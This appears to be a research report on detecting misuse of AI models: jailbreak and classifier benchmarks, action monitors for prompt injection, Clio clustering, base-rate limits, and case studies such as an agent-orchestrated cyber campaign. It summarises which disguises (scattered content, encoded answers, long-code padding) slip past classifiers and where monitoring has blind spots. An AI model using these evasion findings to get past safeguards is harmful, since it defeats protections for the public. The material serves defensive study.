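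Sometimes the policy covers a harm, but the training examples do not resemble the way someone pursues it. Kramár and colleagues tested this using training examples that included short requests for help with an attack and conversations that became malicious over several turns, but not very long prompts, jailbreaks, or requests that another AI model had rewritten to look innocent. The table shows the share of attacks that four classifiers missed.

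| Classifier | Short requests | Requests inside very long prompts | Conversations that turn malicious | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Standard probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Standard probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Redesigned probe, trained without long prompts | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |

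The standard probe missed 10% of harmful requests when they were short, but 88% when they were placed among large amounts of ordinary computer code. Adding long examples to the training data almost removed the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. Redesigning the probe worked nearly as well. Both fixes required the team to discover first that long prompts were a weakness.

Known jailbreaks were also missing from the training examples, yet the probes caught nearly all of them. So a probe that handles one unfamiliar variation well may still fail badly on another. The prompted Gemini model was more consistent, but it flagged 14% of innocent security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 7% for the redesigned probe.

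In other cases, no single message shows the harm. Anthropic's 2025 system could miss such cases, partly because one classifier checked only requests and the other only answers. In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two types of attack that could get past it. One scattered the harmful content through a longer text. The other disguised the answer, sometimes so heavily that only someone who had also read the request could understand it. They replaced the classifier for requests with one that scores each part of an answer in the context of the request, and found that it could replace the classifier for answers too. Even this classifier may miss harm that a user spreads over several accounts or AI companies.

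People paid to attack the older design found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. They found 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new design. That is about half the rate, but the difference could be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. They found one in 198,000 attempts against the final system, which added the probe. Experts outside the paid programme found a jailbreak that worked across all the test questions on an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

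Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that Cunningham and colleagues studied, and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive poor help. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

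### New disguises and new harms

Anthropic's main test of generalisation used new ways of disguising harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training examples, including some entirely new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts with only its own refusal training, and 95% with the classifiers added.

This is a much better result than Snort's 17% on attacks it had no rules for, but the two tests measure different things. All the jailbreak attempts in Anthropic's test sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, and the developers had written the policy about chemical weapons. The classifiers had to recognise a listed harm disguised in unfamiliar ways, so the test covers new techniques at most, not new kinds of harm.

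Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested a wider range of harms. Their benchmark, BELLS, covers 11 categories of harm and contains 990 plain prompts, from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. They simply asked six general models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether each prompt was harmful, and compared the results with those of five specialised detection products. Every general model scored better overall than every specialised product.

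Two of the products did especially badly on plainly worded harmful requests. LLM Guard caught at most about 3% in any category, and Prompt Guard at most 20%. Mariaccia and colleagues explain that such products look for the surface patterns of known jailbreaks. In this respect they work much like signatures, and they miss harmful requests that lack those patterns, even one that asks in plain words how to make a bomb.

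NeMo, the best of the five products, caught about as many plain harmful requests as GPT-4, averaging around 85% across the categories. But it flagged 19% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4. NeMo is a general model, the older GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate instruction. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that the underlying model's ability matters more than special rules or training.

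Sharma and colleagues found the opposite for one narrow harm. Anthropic's trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks about chemical weapons than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when prompted to judge, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. The two findings are compatible because the trained classifiers are themselves general language models with extra training. Starting from a capable model helps a classifier cover many harms, and training it on one harm improves it further on that harm.

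A general model asked whether something is "harmful" still applies a policy, but it is an unwritten one learned in training. All six general models in BELLS caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they caught between 3% and 30% of requests in the category "expert advice". BELLS counts those requests as harmful, while the models classed most of them as harmless. If a new kind of harm also looks like ordinary advice, a general model may miss it for the same reason.

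BELLS may have favoured GPT-4, which helped to label the prompts, although the researchers kept a separate set for testing. They used only single messages, and the models they tested are now old. They had no access to the classifiers that large AI companies use internally.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training on one kind of harm helps models recognise another. They trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to decide whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. They then tested the models on a task they had not been trained for, deciding whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. The cyberattack training produced 75% as much improvement as training directly on the new task, and training on less similar material helped less.

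This is encouraging for misuse that resembles a listed harm. But Martin and Roger had to write a new instruction telling the model what to look for, so someone had already defined the new harm, even though the model had not trained on it.

They also found two ways in which the training goes wrong. In the first, which they call overflowing, a model trained to flag only cyberattacks also began to flag requests about chemical harm and misinformation. These extra flags are false alarms if the operator wants a narrow filter. They could be useful to an operator who hopes to catch unlisted harms, but the operator doesn't choose which extra harms the classifier flags and can't rely on it to flag them.

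The other failure, "sticking", has no such benefit. After training on harmful requests, a model was shown similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes when the user was seeking help with a cyberattack. An operator could therefore rewrite a policy and find that the classifier still applied the old one. More training on following general instructions largely fixed both problems.

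### Does the model itself recognise the harm?

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on lists of examples by using what the main model already represents. A jailbreak may get the model to answer a harmful request, but the model's activations might still mark the request as harmful. If so, a probe that reads those activations could catch new jailbreaks that get past the model's refusals. A monitor called Latent Guard already uses this idea.

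Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested harm monitors on 15 open models, using 38 ways of reading the models' activations. They reworded existing harmful and harmless requests, added persuasive arguments or wrapped them in jailbreaks, then compared each monitor with the model's own refusals.

A monitor can always catch more misuse by flagging more requests, so monitors and models were compared at the same false-alarm rate. If a model refused 50 of 1,000 harmless requests, for example, the monitor's threshold was set so that it also flagged 50 of them. Any remaining difference in detection then came from separating harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

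The result depended on when the activations were measured. Just after the model had processed the request, the activations contained a signal of harm that was largely independent of whether the model would refuse, but this signal became weak when the wording changed. In every model, the original Latent Guard ranked requests less accurately than a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words.

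The activations were more informative just before the model began its reply. Monitors reading them at that point caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. But this advantage tracked the model's own decision to refuse. Part of the advantage came from replies that hedged or refused in unusual words, which the automatic check had counted as answers.

This kind of monitor is therefore a poor safeguard against unfamiliar disguises. If a disguise removes the model's tendency to refuse, it will probably lower the monitor's score too. The monitor may still catch cases in which the model nearly refused.

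Cunningham and colleagues were more positive about probes. They found that combining a probe with a separate trained classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either alone, because the two made partly different mistakes. They trained the probe for a listed domain of harm and tested it on attacks in that domain. Mishra and colleagues asked a different question, whether a probe can act as an independent check on the model it reads, and found little evidence that it can when the wording changed.

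BELLS offers another way to use what a model already represents, which is to ask the model separately whether a request is harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it classed as harmful when Mariaccia and colleagues asked it this way, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The separate question could have stopped these answers without any new examples, but it would not help with a harmful request that the model still classes as harmless when asked separately.

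### Judging words or judging actions

AI agents send emails, change files and make payments, so a monitor can check their actions as well as words. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, compared monitors that judge what people write with monitors that judge what the agent does. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Most of the monitors were general models that scored each step from 1 to 10.

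The transcripts cover two threats. In the first, a user pursues a harmful aim through several requests that each look innocent. In the second, called prompt injection, the user is innocent, but an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

The main measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives two harmful transcripts scores of 9 and 4, and two harmless ones scores of 5 and 2. The harmful transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5. AUC does not depend on the score at which a developer chooses to flag a transcript, which makes monitors easy to compare, but it does not show how many false alarms the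 developer would face in practice.

One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks. Its AUC was 0.96 when the user spread a harmful aim across the conversation, but only 0.52 on prompt injection. When the researchers gave a monitor the same conversations but asked it to judge the agent's current action, its AUC was 0.95 on spread-out harmful aims and 0.99 on prompt injection. Nearly all of the difference came from what they asked the monitor to judge.

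The monitor's score of 0.52 in the prompt injection tests shows that it could not detect whether the agent had obeyed the planted instruction, though it may still have detected the attack. The harmless transcripts also contained the instruction, but the agent ignored it and finished the user's task. A monitor that reacted to the malicious text would therefore flag both harmless and harmful transcripts.

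Even so, judging an agent's actions has an advantage when the misuse is unfamiliar. A new method may use wording that no monitor has processed before, but the agent still has to do something harmful, such as sending private data to a stranger. Similarly, a bank can watch for large payments to new accounts, whatever story the fraudster tells. Judging actions does not help when the harmful product is text, such as a script for a scam call, because the agent takes no separate action.

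Pramod and colleagues also measured the timing of the first flag. They define a harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall aim. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as well timed, while one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

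The monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at detecting misuse. With false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, the monitor that judged actions could flag 94% of the transcripts in which a user spread out a harmful aim. But its first flag fell inside the harm window in only 43%, and no monitor did better than 50%. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early.

An early flag can be useful in a warning system because it gives more lead time. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that they were often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, which are the kind of steps military analysts look for. In one of the 21 cases, though, nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation when the flag was raised. A developer could use early flags to start a quiet review, but blocking the agent each time would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

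The monitors also mistakenly flagged refusals. When the agent declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts on most of the models tested, partly because the conversation sounded dangerous.

Pramod and colleagues argue that their scores probably overstate how well the monitors work. A benchmark needs a list of harmful aims, and nobody can know all such aims in advance. Any safety policy is therefore incomplete, and a real attacker can choose an aim or method that the benchmark lacks. An AUC of 0.99 describes how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless transcripts in the benchmark, which contains only harms that someone thought to include.

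Other features of the benchmark may have made the task easier. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the results of their tools. In the main test, no attacker adapted to the monitors. The limit of 10% false alarms is far looser than the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's system flagged, and misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in the benchmark.

### Learning a method after its first use

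If a classifier misses a new method, the developer can still train it to catch the next attempt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making this the main defence, accepting a few failures and learning from them quickly, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

The researchers tested the idea on six jailbreak techniques. For each technique, a language model took one successful example and wrote 1,000 attempts in the same style about other harmful subjects. The researchers then retrained a classifier on these attempts, which cut the success rate of the six techniques by 99.6%. On variants that the classifier had not trained on, the success rate fell by 93.6%, so about one in sixteen of the previously successful attacks still worked. Retraining barely increased the number of harmless requests that the classifier refused.

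The full set of generated examples cut the average attack success rate across both groups from 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write fixed text patterns, which are similar to signatures. These blocked the original techniques well but lost more of their effectiveness on the variants, much as Snort's rules did.

The six techniques were already public, and the researchers made the variants by changing those techniques in known ways. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker who knew how the defence learned might design a method to exploit it. The experiment therefore shows that the defence learned quickly about variants, which are the lowest grade of novelty.

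Several of the same people went on to build Anthropic's classifiers, which developers can update in another way, by changing the written policy. If a new threat appears, they can add a category, generate new examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues used this flexibility to build classifiers for chemical weapons from a new policy. Their earlier prototype had covered a broader range of weapons.

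More training examples are not always enough for a classifier to recognise new attacks. Some of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe produced answers that made no sense without the request. A classifier given only the answers lacked the information to recognise these attacks, however many examples it was trained on. Anthropic had to change the classifier's input, which is a larger job than retraining it.

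Martin and Roger's work helps when a developer has only a few examples of a new kind of misuse. They mixed a small set of examples from the target task with examples of cyberattack requests, and the results were still improving when the cyberattack examples outnumbered the others by 14 to 1. A developer could therefore make up for a shortage of new examples with old examples of a related harm, if there is one. The developer would also need to check that the retrained classifier was following the new policy rather than the old one.

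According to Peng and colleagues, fast learning can prevent serious harm only if the developer discovers a misuse method and updates the system before many people use that method, and if each failure does little damage. These conditions may hold when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer can step in partway. They do not hold if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

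Finding the first example of a new technique may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Peng and colleagues assumed that a separate check would identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they supplied the first example of each technique themselves. A developer facing a new method has to find that example among millions of ordinary conversations, possibly without an existing category that fits it.

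## Can monitoring find misuse that nobody has defined?

A developer can search for the first example of a new method of misuse without describing it in advance. Software picks out unusual activity, or groups similar activity together, and people decide whether any of it is harmful, so the software needs no list of harms. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper about finding misbehaviour by AI agents, calls this unsupervised monitoring.

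Software that only suggests what to look at has no detection rate in the usual sense. *Hodoscope* instead counts how many actions a reviewer must examine before finding a real problem. If the software ranks a new kind of fraud 40th, a reviewer who only has time for 30 actions will miss it.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its five steps.

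1. **Extract features.** A program counts the messages in each conversation. A language model identifies the language and summarises what the user wants, leaving out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, often thousands. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
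3. **Describe.** Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. **Arrange.** Claude organises the clusters into a hierarchy, so that "Assistance writing a dark comedy" might sit under "Writing assistance".
5. **Review.** Analysts explore the clusters on a map or a tree. They can colour them by a feature, such as how often Claude refused, and pass anything suspicious to the enforcement team.

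Tamkin and colleagues estimate that sorting 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, 10 million would cost less than $5,000, so staff time limits monitoring more than computing does.

Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, rewording a request does not necessarily hide it. But its clustering algorithm, k-means, assigns every conversation to a cluster, even if the conversation fits none of them, so a single strange request may end up in a cluster with an ordinary title. Clio is good at revealing unexpected groups of conversations, but it is not an anomaly detector in the strict sense, which would try to pick out the single strange request.

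To test the sorting, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 everyday topics. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations on 18 harmful or unethical topics. The researchers suspect it fell partly because Claude was evasive about these topics and partly because some of them overlapped.

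These figures are weak evidence of whether Clio can find new misuse, because the researchers gave it the correct list of topics for the final sorting step. The harmful topics also averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so none was rare. When Clio invented its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a heading where a new method of misuse could easily go unnoticed.

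### What Clio found

Anthropic's first safety use for Clio was finding coordinated abuse. In late September 2024, the company found a network of automated accounts generating spam to push websites up search rankings, according to *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper. Each conversation was acceptable by itself, since anyone may ask for website keywords. The abuse became visible only when Clio grouped many accounts asking for keywords on the same topic.

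Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the network appeared on Clio's map as a cluster separate from the popular uses. Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam, but the accounts had worded their requests carefully. Clio also exposed a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

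Anthropic's rules already prohibited all three activities. Clio had found known harms that were hard to see in single conversations, which is useful, but it had not discovered a new kind of harm.

The second use was monitoring when new risks seemed likely. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff had tested the feature but doubted they had thought of every risk, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped staff refine safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't describe any new method of misuse.

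Before the US elections that year, staff had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on the selection. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already banned. The search did not require a list of harms, but someone still had to choose elections as the subject, so a new harm in an unrelated subject would have been outside the sample.

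Clio's third use was to check the misuse classifiers. Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell perfectly together.

The disagreements were more useful than the overall figure. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless conversations, including requests for CV help and discussions of combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

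The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct in this comparison. The scores had agreed well with human ratings in an earlier check of 200 conversations, but if Claude and the classifiers both miss a new harm, comparing them will not reveal it.

### When the first case is a single user

In ordinary use, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a small cluster could identify a person or a small company. This threshold and Clio's other privacy protections seem to work together. In one test, about 10% of the raw conversations contained identifying information, but none of the final cluster descriptions did.

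But a new method of misuse may begin with one person. Suppose a fraudster works out how to deceive the AI agents that pay household bills, and refines the idea in a dozen conversations from one account. If those conversations formed a cluster at all, an ordinary Clio run would discard it. If 50 others copied the method, the cluster might become large enough to keep, but by then some households would probably have lost money.

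For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore removes the size threshold and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Users lose some of Clio's usual protection and must rely on Anthropic to control who has access.

Even without the threshold, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful" for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Sampling makes this harder, since a random sample of 100,000 from 10 million conversations has a 1% chance of including any particular one.

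Another Anthropic system, described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025), usually examines one user at a time. A language model writes a short summary of each exchange, then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the overall pattern. This can expose a user who has Claude click on a web page thousands of times to cheat advertisers, even though a single click might just be a software test.

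The model receives a list of possible harms and instructions to flag anything else overtly harmful. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough.

This is better evidence that monitoring can go beyond a written list than Clio's spam network is. But explosives are a familiar danger, and the model could recognise the risk from its general training. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst real misuse Sumers and colleagues had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

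Reviewing one user at a time also fails if an attacker divides the work between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to link related activity across accounts while it is still going on. Re-sorting all the conversations after every action would take too long, so the software matches each new transcript to an existing cluster. When a cluster reaches a set threshold, a language model reads its transcripts together and judges whether they belong to a misuse campaign. This could give earlier warning than a periodic Clio run, but the model still has to recognise the campaign as harmful.

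### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are misuse. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000 harmless conversations. About one flagged conversation in 1,050 is misuse. If each took five minutes to review, the developer would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

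Catching the last five cases would barely change this proportion. Reducing the false positive rate would change it much more, as the table shows with the detection rate held at 95%.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 105,000 | about 95 | 50% |
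| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 90% |

Half the alarms will be real if there are 95 false alarms to match the 95 true ones. That requires a false positive rate of 95 in 9,999,900, or about 1 in 105,000. If there were only 10 cases of misuse a day, the rate would have to be about 1 in a million.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for computer networks. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real. If the detector caught 70% of intrusions, that figure would fall only to 58%.

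Axelsson was also concerned about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. He cited research suggesting that most operators of power stations, mills and ships would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. A reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

The base rate of AI misuse is unknown and depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Those bans cover violations of every kind, so the base rate is much higher for a monitor that detects any violation than for one that detects only a new and dangerous method.

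Waiting for more evidence before responding to an alarm can reduce the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Suppose one account in 100,000 is harmful, and each conversation triggers an alarm with the same 95% and 1% probabilities as before. The chance that an account is harmful is about 0.1% after one alarm, about 8% after alarms on two conversations in a row, and about 90% after three.

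This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often aren't. A crime novelist may trigger the monitor every day for the same innocent reason. Waiting for a second alarm also uses up lead time, and an attacker who needs only one answer never triggers one.

Clustering can help by grouping harmful conversations together. If 10 million conversations form 10,000 clusters, the average cluster has 1,000. If all 100 harmful conversations fell into one cluster of that size, one in ten conversations there would be harmful, compared with one in 100,000 overall. If they were scattered across 100 clusters of that size, each would contain one harmful conversation and 999 harmless ones. Clustering therefore helps most once a method of misuse has become common enough to form a pattern.

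In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as carefully as real ones. Clio is one tool for doing this. When it shows that many false alarms come from requests for help with CVs, a developer can correct them all at once.

### Why anomaly detection disappoints outside the laboratory

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gave five main reasons why network operators rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors, even though researchers had published many successful tests.

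- Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something completely new. An anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity, and it is risky to assume that everything outside those examples is an attack.
- Errors are expensive. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a missed intrusion can do serious damage and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.
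- An anomaly score does not explain what happened or whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.
- Normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, so unusual activity is often harmless.
- Fair tests are difficult. Realistic data are scarce, partly for privacy reasons, and attackers change their behaviour to avoid detection.

Language models partly close the semantic gap. Older detectors might only flag a connection as unusual, while Clio gives a cluster a readable title and Sumers and colleagues' system cites the exchanges behind its report. An analyst can understand these results faster, but the descriptions can be wrong and may not show what the user intends.

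Sommer and Paxson thought anomaly detection could still work, and they advised researchers to define the threat clearly and keep the task narrow. Anthropic did something similar when it ran Clio on computer use or election conversations, where staff had some idea of what normal activity looked like. A narrow search produces fewer irrelevant results, but it gives up some of the breadth that makes anomaly detection attractive for finding new misuse.

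Axelsson acknowledged that some anomaly detectors may have more evidence than he assumed in his calculation. These detectors look for a change in one person's behaviour, such as when a thief takes over an account, and that change may affect many records. This argument is weaker for a new account created only for misuse, because the detector has no earlier behaviour to use for comparison.

Diverse usage and the difficulty of testing still make undefined misuse hard to find. Platformer reports that the three most popular uses of Claude make up only about 23% of conversations, with the rest spread across a very wide range of less common uses, so unusual requests are normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detector to accept bad behaviour as ordinary. No published test of Clio or hierarchical summarisation measures how much unlisted misuse either one misses, and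 measuring this would require someone to know about the misuse already.

### What investigators add

People still have to work out what an unusual pattern means. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that does this work, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. An outside lead can begin with the harm. For example, if a bank reported a strange series of payments, investigators could search for the AI accounts involved, even if the conversations on those accounts had looked ordinary.

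The investigators then reconstruct what the person did, identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They also pass their findings to colleagues who improve the classifiers and policies.

Investigators can also tell whether a method is new, which an anomaly score can't show. They compare it with earlier operations and other companies' reports. For example, one influence operation used invented personas to encourage a real influencer, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes this tactic as apparently new.

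Their judgement also depends on indicators, which can become outdated. A complex attack on many victims used to suggest a well-funded group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because individuals can now run such campaigns with AI. The same report describes criminals who used a stolen API key, a code that gives a program access to a model, for about three weeks. Activity through a stolen key can appear to come from the legitimate customer.

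Anthropic says it chose the cases in this report because they were notable and novel, and that they aren't typical. The cases show that investigators can uncover complicated misuse, but not what share of it they uncover.

### What no provider can see

A developer can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. The security expert Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, in June 2025, that malicious users would be running their models locally by the following year, and that outsiders would no longer be able to see their activity in this way.

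His prediction was too sweeping, because some capable attackers still use company-hosted models. Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse up to August of that year, including by suspected state-sponsored groups. But the report can't show how many others have moved to private models. If a developer catches fewer attackers, it may be because there is less misuse or because the attackers have left.

Some activity on a developer's own service is also hard to examine. Anthropic excludes certain customers from Clio, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed by contract not to keep. Such contracts protect confidential work, but investigators who later learn of a new method of misuse have no past records to search for it.

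A low number of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor covers all the traffic, and a developer's own decisions can also leave gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its blocking classifiers for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

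Even complete records from one company may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may use different AI models at different stages, and that they usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts. If a fraudster divides the work this way, clustering across accounts cannot reveal the whole operation, because the accounts are in different companies' databases.

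Companies can share what they find. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), OpenAI welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic because they showed activity that OpenAI could not see. But published reports can be slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted as early as December 2025. Anthropic also shares some intelligence directly with governments and other companies, which could warn them sooner, but only after someone has noticed that a fragment of an operation is suspicious.

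## How new has the recorded misuse of AI been?

Most of the AI misuse that companies have publicly described relies on methods that someone had already catalogued. The main novelty since 2025 is that attackers combine familiar steps by having an AI agent carry out the whole series with little human help. A few cases involve a new technique for a known harm. Clearly new kinds of harm are hard to find in the record, but companies would also be least likely to notice and report them.

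### Matching 832 accounts to a catalogue

The largest published analysis, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares the accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that analysts have seen cyberattackers use. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, or purposes of an attacker's steps, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that purpose, many of them divided into more specific sub-techniques.

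The team summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observed actions, covering all 14 tactics and 482 sub-techniques, and every action fitted an existing entry.

Most of the accounts were used to prepare attacks. About two-thirds (560) were used to develop malware with Claude, and 84% were used to seek help with avoiding detection. Only 54 were used for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year.

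Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying these factors, as many risk formulas do, would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

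The number of techniques an account used predicted its score only weakly. The correlation was 0.27, which means it explains about 7% of the variation in scores. The attacker's technical skill was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The choice of techniques mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some familiar indicators can therefore still help identify dangerous users.

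The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were getting more help from AI with the riskiest work, though they acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise.

### GTG-1002 and the missing entry

One account holder received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-1002 and suspects that a state sponsored it. The attacker broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025.

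By the catalogue's count, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in its orchestration. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to publicly available security-testing tools. Claude then ran the tools itself, from the first survey of a target to the theft of data, and chose each step based on what it had found so far. Most of the other account holders had asked for software or advice and done the rest themselves.

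ATT&CK had entries for the techniques but none for an AI agent that links them and decides what to do next on its own. GTG-1002 was therefore a new combination of known techniques, the second of the four grades of novelty.

A monitor built from the old list would probably have flagged GTG-1002, since it used 30 listed techniques. But the list would have given reviewers little idea of how dangerous the account was. If they had worked through the flagged accounts in order of how many techniques each one used, GTG-1002 would have been among dozens of less dangerous cases, and they might have reached it late.

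Since the campaign, Anthropic has begun to develop indicators of orchestration, such as many steps carried out without human instruction. It has also begun discussing new ATT&CK entries with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

The argument that orchestration explains the danger depends heavily on this one case. The risk score includes impact, so an attacker who broke into several governments might have scored near the top even if people had typed every command. Using an agent was also common. About 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, and their risk was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts that used only the chat interface. GTG-1002 differed in how much of the operation it had handed over to the agent. Guru and colleagues describe this but do not measure it across the other accounts.

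### What a perfect fit can't show

Because of how the accounts entered the study, the 13,873 matches cannot show that attackers who use AI almost never do anything new.

Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators first had to catch the accounts. Accounts using a method that neither detected would not have been banned, so they could not be studied. Guru and colleagues then selected the banned accounts with enough detail to map onto the ATT&CK catalogue, so accounts whose activity was hard to describe in its terms were less likely to be included.

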